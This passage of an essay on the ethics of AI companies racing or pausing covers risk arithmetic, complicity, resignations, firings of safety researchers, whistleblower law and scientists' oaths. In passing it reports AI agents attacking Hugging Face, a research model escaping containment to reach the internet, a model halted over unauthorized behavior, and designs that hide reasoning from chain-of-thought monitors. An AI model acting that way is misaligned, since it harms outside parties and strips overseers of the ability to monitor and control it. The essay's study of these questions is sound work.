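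There is some support for this. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that in September 2026 Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged to do the same. This is one example, and both companies were under public pressure at the time. Competition can also have the opposite effect. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

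Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and adds that a company can influence others without being in the lead, though less strongly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes from this that the race to the top is a poor reason to stay in front. By racing, Anthropic induces others to race, and Mowshowitz thinks even its best practices are far from adequate. Nobody has measured either effect, so the claim that Anthropic's influence outweighs the speed it adds is a judgment.

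### Is it wrong even if it lowers the risk?

Some critics would reject the argument against stopping unilaterally even if all its factual claims were true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says that building something that might kill everyone looks like breaking a moral constraint, and that anyone who does it needs an extremely good reason. SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") is Alexander's name for the view that careful companies, employees and countries should stop even if their rivals do not.

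Alexander replied with analogies, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). War is evil, but we don't ask Ukraine to surrender or its arms suppliers to stop work. It would be good if nobody had nuclear weapons, but a country need not give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. Pace answers with a case in which Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. A government that had already stopped the cartels would surely arrest the citizens too.

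Pace's story reflects the danger that a careful company's AI could kill people who have no part in the race. The example of Ukraine leaves this out, because Ukraine's weapons mainly endanger the invader. But the Mexican government in Pace's story is strong enough to stop everyone. Alexander also wants governments to stop everyone, so the two disagree only about what a company should do if governments won't. Pace doesn't say what the citizens should do if the cartels are about to win and nobody else can prevent it.

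### A disagreement about baselines

Some invented numbers show why people can agree on the risks and still disagree about whether a company does harm. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe depends on what a careful company and its rivals do:

| Situation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The careful company leaves and the others continue | 10% |
| The careful company stays and the others continue | 8% |
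| All companies stop | 1% |

If the company stays, everyone's risk is two percentage points lower than if it alone left, but seven points higher than if all companies stopped. The company and its critics can therefore accept all three figures and still disagree about whether it protects people or endangers them.

Both comparisons leave out who causes the catastrophe. Say that when the company stays, its own system accounts for three points of the 8% and its rivals' systems for five. By staying, it prevents five points of risk from its rivals and adds three of its own. A weighted do-no-harm rule then permits it to stay only if

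5 > 3(1 + λ), that is, if λ < 2/3.

With a λ of 1, the company should leave, even though the world would then be more dangerous. A constraint against causing harm also implies that it should leave. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who cares mainly about the victims, because each of them is safer if the company stays.

The narrower rule against raising a person's overall risk permits the company to stay if the right comparison is with what would happen if it left and its rivals continued. That comparison is reasonable when the company is choosing whether to leave, since it can't make the others stop. But the same reasoning applies to each rival that is a little more careful than the rest. As with the two fires in Wisconsin, the companies together raise the risk from 1% to 8%, even though no single company makes people worse off by staying.

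A company's own conduct may also affect what the others do. Let p be the chance that its departure leads to a general stop. The risk if it leaves is then

10% − 9p percentage points,

where p runs from 0 to 1. Leaving is better than staying if this is below 8%, which means that p must be greater than 2/9, or about 22%. Someone who thinks a dramatic exit would shock governments into action might put p that high. Someone who expects the news to be forgotten in a week would not.

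Leaving for good is also not the only way to stop. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company should halt its work on capabilities, define the pause in its own terms and move staff to safety research and to products. If the others didn't follow, it would resume training. Suppose that the lost time raised the risk to 8.5% in that case. The company should then try a pause if

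8.5 − 7.5p < 8,

which requires a p of only about 7%. On these numbers a trial pause is a much better bet than leaving for good. Irving admits a practical difficulty, which is that a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and companies seldom act on evidence of that kind.

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. Such a pledge requires nothing of the company until every rival has agreed, so it does little to bring about agreement. A company that pauses first gives its rivals and their governments something to respond to.

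The 1% figure is relevant only if a general stop is possible. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday disputes that a pause is infeasible (Weinberg, 2026, *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*). The group proposes that factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models, and that chips that can only run approved models gradually replace the existing stock. It concludes that a pause of at least a decade is feasible if world leaders would prefer one, provided that the others also paused or that they could detect cheating in time. This answers a technical objection but doesn't show that the leaders are willing.

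A company that justifies its work by the competition argument therefore has a further duty to help make a general stop or slowdown possible, because its excuse depends on there being none. If it lobbied against one, it would be helping to create the situation that excuses it. Anthropic partly meets this duty by asking for laws that would bind both it and its rivals. But Amodei thinks a general stop would be undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits.

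### What the companies did in 2026

A company can justify holding back a model by saying either that the danger has passed a limit or that waiting will do more good than harm. In their 2026 decisions, companies mixed these two kinds of reason and switched between them.

In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do is a limit on harm, and keeping it hurts a company most when competition is fiercest. In the report that Fudan summarizes, Anthropic defends its approach by arguing that one laboratory's pause achieves much less than a coordinated one. This argument replaces the limit with a comparison of outcomes. If it is sound, Anthropic had good reason to make the change, but outsiders lost a promise they could have held the company to.

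On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Four weeks earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Axios reported the pause in an article about OpenAI's plan to rewrite its safety rules. The pause looks like a short, partial limit on harm.

On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and more capable versions of the agents in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. The essay still weighs the harms of building AI against those of not building it. It argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless, so Amodei's company should look for a middle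 way. In an interview published the same day, Altman spoke in terms of a limit, calling it "unacceptable" to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. The Business Times also reports that OpenAI was considering a slowdown, preferably with the rest of the industry, and that it was unclear whether competition law would allow companies to coordinate one.

From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. This is the clearest case of a limit on harm, because the company stopped in response to a specific containment failure. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order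 to halt.

During that pause, on September 28, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. Halting the rollout looks more like enforcing a minimum standard than striking a balance.

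Several scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is useful but limited, because we know what brakes are for and how often they fail, whereas Baronchelli acknowledged that OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely the model was to do harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford was pleased that the company had stopped but wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions don't depend only on the company's own process.

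On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organizers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By November 24, the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

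The statement judges the company against a limit. Amodei's November 30 essay gives the company's position that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. Both claims can be true. In the invented example, a company that lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8% has done some good, but an 8% risk is still unsafe.

The Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. They wanted to limit harm. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Anthropic's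 last point is correct, so withholding a model addresses only part of the risk.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

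Amodei said that no incident had led to the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The stated reason is therefore to limit harm, but Anthropic set the limit itself and decides when it has met it. The company used the time to protect its models' weights against theft and to improve their alignment (how well their behavior matches what their developers intend). Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Amodei said the company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

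Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can check any of this, because Anthropic is the only source for the original date and no outsider will see when training starts. A securities filing of October 26 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. A false statement in the filing would have exposed the company to legal action, which is a fairly good reason to believe that the delay was real. Anthropic also released new versions of its main products on November 9. The blog concludes that investors did not see the delay as a cost, since the shares rose on the day of the announcement. But it also notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the price is poor evidence either way.

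Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" by industry standards. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up half of that lead. It seems much less substantial when compared with the danger Amodei describes.

Anthropic also announced an experiment in which, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models will pass before humans lose control, and calculates that the 14-day waits would delay that loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

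Six generations is a guess, but the calculation is useful because Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Over six generations, waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, which is about the lower end of that range. The 14-day rule would add only 84 days. These totals are upper limits, because a company can do other research while it waits.

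Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. This is hard to dispute if a company is on that course and a delay would postpone the destruction. Amodei would deny both conditions. He says that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely, and that a long delay by one company would let others take the lead. The announcement could still have included an offer to extend the 14 days if rivals adopted the same rule, which would have tested whether they were willing to follow.

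### The harm of waiting

Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to make it possible to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even partly right, a one-year delay would mean that some people die of diseases that could have been cured in time.

AI already has a documented benefit in breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading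 workload by 44%.

These figures concern detection and don't show how many lives the system saves. But if a health service had good evidence of the benefit and still put off using the system for another year, some women would be diagnosed later. Under the usual distinction between doing and allowing harm, the service would be allowing that harm, so someone who gives extra weight to doing harm would count it for less, though the women might not see why.

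On balance, the trial supports caution about frontier models. A system that reads X-ray images doesn't depend on the next general-purpose model, so those women lose nothing from Anthropic's delay. The researchers also showed the benefit in a randomized trial, the kind of evidence drug regulators ask for. A company that cites medical benefits as a reason to hurry should say which of them need the more dangerous model.

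Some probably will, since a more capable system may find cures that current ones can't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that delaying such a system by a year costs 10 million lives, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

10 million / 8 billion = 0.125%,

or an eighth of a percentage point. That is with λ at zero. If deaths that the company causes count double, a sixteenth of a point is enough.

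So cost-benefit reasoning alone can justify a long delay if the delay lowers the risk. But if a careless rival overtook the company during the delay, that could raise the risk and lose the cures as well. The result also depends on how the company uses the time. Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn from them how to control dangerous ones, and that researchers can learn a lot from current models. A company that delays a model should therefore say in advance what it intends to learn and what result would let it go ahead, and let an outside evaluator judge whether it got that result.

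## Working for a company one believes is dangerous

Executives decide when to train or release a model, but they need researchers to do the work. A researcher who believes the product could be catastrophic has to decide whether to help. People who take such jobs often argue that someone else would do the work if they refused, which is a personal version of the competition argument.

### George the chemist

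The philosopher Bernard Williams described the standard case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's work, which supports them all, is straining the family. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post will otherwise go to a young chemist with no scruples, who would probably advance the research faster.

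If only results count, George should obviously take the job, since his family gains and the weapons arrive later. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, let alone the obvious one. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Utilitarianism, the theory that we should always produce the best total result, makes George as responsible for the keener chemist's weapons as for his own.

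Williams used "integrity" to mean the connection between a person's actions and the commitments they have built their life around. George's opposition to these weapons is one such commitment. If he must drop it whenever someone else's plans make dropping it useful, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense".

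One objection is that terrible people have deep commitments too, so integrity can't justify an act by itself. Another is that George wants fewer chemical weapons, and his refusal will lead to more of them. He can seem self-indulgent, avoiding guilt at the victims' expense. Williams later answered that this charge fits only someone thinking about his own virtue, and George may be thinking about the weapons. That answer defends George's motives, but the victims are no better off. Williams gives George a good reason to refuse, but it doesn't necessarily outweigh every other consideration.

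### Would someone else do it?

George knows exactly what will happen if he refuses. A real applicant has to guess, and the replaceability argument depends on the guess:

1. If I refuse the job, the company will hire someone else.
2. That person will do at least as much harm in the job as I would.
3. So I add no harm by taking it.
4. I would also do some good that the other person would not.
5. So I may take the job.

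MacAskill defended a version of this in 2014 for people who take morally controversial jobs in order to give away much of their pay.

The first premise assumes a fixed number of posts. Suppose that a 1% rise in pay leads employers to offer d% fewer posts and attracts s% more workers. One more person willing to do the work then raises the number employed by

d / (d + s).

George's laboratory has one vacancy whatever the salary, so d is zero and his willingness to work there adds no workers. If d and s are equal, each willing person adds half a worker. A company that hires nearly everyone good enough at the going rate has a high d, and if d is 4 and s is 1, each willing person adds 0.8 of a worker. AI companies compete hard for a small number of outstanding researchers, so the argument is probably weakest for the people they most want to hire.

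The second premise depends on the job. If a brilliant researcher refuses to make models more capable, the replacement will probably be slower at it, which reduces the harm. On a safety team, a worse replacement means less protection. But an applicant can't assume a perfect replacement when counting the harm and a poor one when counting the good. Christiano's critic found the same inconsistency in the defense of RLHF. Someone who joins a safety team should be able to say what they would do that the next candidate would not, such as apply a rare skill or object when others keep quiet.

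George also has a practical problem that a safety researcher doesn't. He helps the world only by working less hard than his rival would have, and his employer may notice. A safety researcher can do good by doing the job well.

Besides doing their jobs, respected safety researchers who join the company can make it easier to recruit other people and reassure regulators, even if it ignores their advice. A less respected replacement would lend the company less credibility.

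Many researchers hope to change a company from within, but a case at OpenAI is discouraging. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to the company on October 29, 2026. The letter cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

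This is one case, and newspapers are less likely to report objections that succeed. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining might leave. A researcher who has ruled out resigning, perhaps because of unvested shares, has given up much of the influence that was supposed to justify staying.

### Complicity

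The replaceability argument considers only the difference a person makes. It leaves out complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. Philosophers usually judge complicity by contribution (how much the person helped), knowledge (including what the person should have known), and intention (whether the person shared the wrongdoer's aim). A locksmith who sells tools to a man he knows to be a burglar has contributed knowingly but may not want the burglary to happen, while the burglar's partner does want it to happen.

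So many aircraft bombed Dresden in 1945 that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction. In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz holds each crew member accountable anyway, because each intentionally took part. On this view, people can't excuse their participation by saying that someone else would have done it.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that complicity requires knowingly contributing to a wrong, but not sharing the wrongdoer's aim. How complicit someone is depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible they are for helping, and how much their help contributed. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes it worse. Lepora and Goodin also think it can be right to be complicit. After the 1994 Rwandan genocide, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the organizers of the killing controlled. The food kept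 innocent people alive but also helped the killers regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other sections stayed for a time.

To apply any of this to an AI company, we need to know what the wrong is. No catastrophe has happened, so the wrong would have to be the risk the company imposes on people. If the company makes everyone safer by staying in the race, there may be no wrong to be complicit in. The disagreement about baselines therefore applies to its employees too.

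Suppose the company is doing wrong. A team that raises a model's capabilities contributes directly, because it makes the thing that is dangerous. Its members have heard the warnings, often from their own chief executive. They don't intend a disaster, but they do intend to make the model more powerful, so they are in roughly the position of a locksmith who helps a customer he knows is a burglar.

A safety team has the same knowledge as the rest of the company but aims to reduce the danger. How much it still contributes to that danger depends on what the company does with its work. An evaluator whose findings can stop a release contributes little. A researcher who makes a model well-behaved enough to sell may contribute a good deal, as the history of RLHF suggests. A safety team is in the worst position when the company overrules it and then publicly cites it as proof of caution.

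### Advice to job seekers

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, has published *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job in order to do more good?* by Benjamin Todd and MacAskill. They conclude that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to take a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the benefits seem greater. People easily misjudge such trade-offs, the harm may violate someone's rights, and there is usually another job that does about as much good without it. This is more cautious than MacAskill's 2014 argument, and the caution seems justified, because an applicant for a highly paid job has an obvious motive to believe in replaceability.

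The organization's guide to leading AI companies, first published in 2023, advises readers to judge each role separately. Some jobs in safety and security may be among the best ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe, while jobs that mainly advance capabilities could do serious harm.

Others think that nobody worried about catastrophe should join such a company, as the view Alexander calls SURA implies. Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, made a narrower proposal in 2024. He urged 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board, arguing that the company had shown it could not be trusted.

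The best argument for a general refusal is that people are harder to replace when many refuse together. In 2026, 1,386 people signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, a signatory who was then a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading AI companies. A company could replace any one of them within months, but would struggle to replace them all.

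But if only worried researchers refuse to join, people who see little danger will run the safety tests. So the case for refusing, though strong for capabilities work, is much weaker for a safety job with real influence. Anyone who takes such a job should decide in advance what would make them leave, since their reason for joining may stop being true.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves the bomb project

Rotblat had this kind of reason for working on the atomic bomb, because he wanted to deter Hitler from using a German one. He described what happened next in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985).

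Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944, as part of the British team under James Chadwick. In March, over dinner at Chadwick's house, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The only source for this remark is Rotblat's own account, published some forty years later. Toward the end of the year, Chadwick told Rotblat that the Germans had given up their bomb program, and Rotblat asked to leave.

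Security officers had a file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that parts of it were invented, and they let him leave on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife. She had been trapped in Poland when the war began, and she died in the Holocaust. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

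Rotblat wrote that many colleagues stayed on the project out of scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Nothing suggests that Rotblat's departure delayed the bomb, which the project tested less than seven months later. But objecting from inside also failed. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but it never reached President Truman. Rotblat had promised silence, so he could not use his resignation to warn anyone at the time. His influence came later, when he campaigned against nuclear weapons, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize and proposed an oath for young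 scientists.

Rotblat's case supports leaving a job when its justification disappears, whether or not leaving changes the outcome. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI. The Allies were racing only Germany to build the bomb, and their intelligence services could find out that Germany had dropped out. An AI company will probably always be able to name another rival.

### Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

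On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI, so his work had made models more capable. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

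Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. This illustrates how a safety team's reputation can help a company hire people who don't work on safety.

He did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He told *The Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere. According to the summary of the interview in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI with broadly superhuman abilities unless governments stepped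 in or the whole industry slowed down.

In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the risks well but found the competition argument convincing. He considered joining the race an arrogant gamble for a private company. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it was all happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

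Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Leaving then is good evidence that he was sincere, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. It doesn't show that he was right about the danger. But *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger stayed despite agreeing about the danger, so the two men differ mainly over what a worried person should do.

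Coxon accepted that his resignation would not slow the race by itself. His first post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown four days after it. We can't tell how much Coxon influenced that call, because METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had come out in late August and the petition on pacing was already circulating. Still, Coxon turned out to be much harder to replace as a witness than as a researcher at Anthropic. The next person to resign with the same message will probably get less attention.

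### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

On October 1, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang, who had stayed and argued for changes from inside the company. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which the *Hindustan Times* reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Korbak and Balesni were known for their work on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the notes a model writes while it works through a problem. Investigators used such notes to learn how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Over the summer, the three worried that companies might adopt designs that write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it at OpenAI and later helped write a similar one.

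On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful and revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company fired them a week later.

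OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

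The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorized him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak said "talking to METR" was his job, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

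Wang's case is different. OpenAI told her it had fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and a do-no-harm rule might even support keeping a powerful but opaque design secret. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, and the disappearing messages make it harder for either side to prove what the researchers shared. Both sides have an obvious interest in having their own accounts believed.

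The firings can discourage other employees, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organizations or raise concerns. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The company said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so in any case. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and wanted answers by November 13.

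### What the law protects

An employee can't easily follow a do-no-harm rule if it means losing their job. They need a right to refuse harmful work, protection when they disclose a danger, and someone to report it to who can act. American law provides the right to refuse only in narrow cases and the other two in part.

California protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but training a dangerous model is usually legal. The whistleblower section of SB 53, the state's AI safety law, doesn't mention refusing work, according to the text published by FindLaw. Researchers also lack the binding professional code that a licensed engineer could cite. In practice, the main option for researchers who object to such work is to resign.

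SB 53 protects some disclosures. Any employee may report a violation of the law, including a false statement by a large developer about how it manages catastrophic risks. Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

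LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps. It is unclear exactly which employees the second rule covers. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although companies often rely on them for safety tests. A risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and neither would a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out. An employee who had foreseen only what happened at Hugging Face would probably not have been protected, unless OpenAI was also violating its own published safety framework or some other legal duty.

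The rules of proof are better for employees. A fired employee has to show that a protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in yearly revenue above which a developer counts as large. The employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to intervene.

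SB 53 also limits how companies can use contracts to keep people silent. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now bars developers from using a contract to block a report that the law protects, but it doesn't cover warnings to the public, which Kokotajlo wanted to give.

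A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect contractors and former employees too, and cover substantial and specific dangers without requiring a minimum number of deaths. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

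SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform directors every quarter. An employee can also go to California's attorney general or a federal authority. But LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal agency has established authority over these risks. Officials may therefore be unable to act on a report, even if the employee can make it safely.

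SB 53 doesn't cover reports of catastrophic danger made to journalists, the public or outside evaluators, so it would not have covered Coxon's posts or the OpenAI researchers' conversations with Greenblatt. A company can fill part of this gap by giving its staff permission in advance to talk to outsiders. In October, when Anthropic agreed to give METR the kind of access that Amodei had promised evaluators, it told its employees to share information with METR's staff. It excluded some subjects, including model design, which was what the three OpenAI researchers were most worried about.

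## Oaths for scientists and AI engineers, and whether oaths change conduct

Researchers who object to dangerous work have few laws and no binding professional code to rely on. Some scientists and doctors have proposed an oath instead, in which researchers would publicly promise not to use their skills to do harm. Supporters hope that people who take it will behave better and find it easier to refuse an employer who asks them to break it.

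### From the atomic bomb to AI

In *New Atlantis*, a utopian story from the 1620s by the English philosopher Francis Bacon, scientists decide together which discoveries to reveal and swear to keep the others secret. Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*, writes that this is why English-language writers sometimes call scientists' oaths "Baconian".

Fear of nuclear weapons inspired many of the modern proposals. In 1969 the philosopher Karl Popper adapted the physician's oath for science students. They would serve the growth of knowledge and respect their teachers, but their overriding loyalty would be to mankind, as a doctor's is to the patient. In 1988 physics students in Buenos Aires organized a symposium on disarmament, which produced an oath that the university's science faculty was still using at graduations more than two decades later. Graduates promise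 to do only research they believe to be in the interest of society and peace, and not to work merely for pay or prestige, or because an employer or politician tells them to. Lemarchand, who helped run the symposium, found that new oaths were proposed most frequently when the world had the most nuclear warheads, with 70,586 in 1986.

Joseph Rotblat, who had left the atomic bomb project, called for a voluntary oath for young scientists in his 1995 Nobel lecture. Student Pugwash USA was already promoting such a pledge. People who sign it promise to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act, and not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm people or the environment. The word "intended" leaves out harm that a scientist foresees but doesn't want, which is the kind that worries most AI researchers.

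The idea reached AI in 2018, when the Microsoft executives Brad Smith and Harry Shum suggested in the company's book *The Future Computed* that a Hippocratic oath for coders could make sense. Two months later Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a draft based on a modern version of the medical oath. In 2019 the British mathematician Hannah Fry called for an oath that would also cover mathematicians, and complained that ethics was at best an add-on in their training.

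Physicians wrote two of the later proposals. Nikolaos Siafakas, a lung specialist at the University of Crete, published *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* in 2021. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after Geoffrey Hinton. Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, had just recited the physician's oath beside a son entering medical school. Suskind offers the text as a starting point for people who know the field better. *The Oath of Researchers and Developers* (Gams, 2025) covers all of science and technology and adds worked examples to each clause.

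### What the oaths ask for

| Oath | Bans on certain work | Duties of care | Duties to disclose | Statements of purpose |
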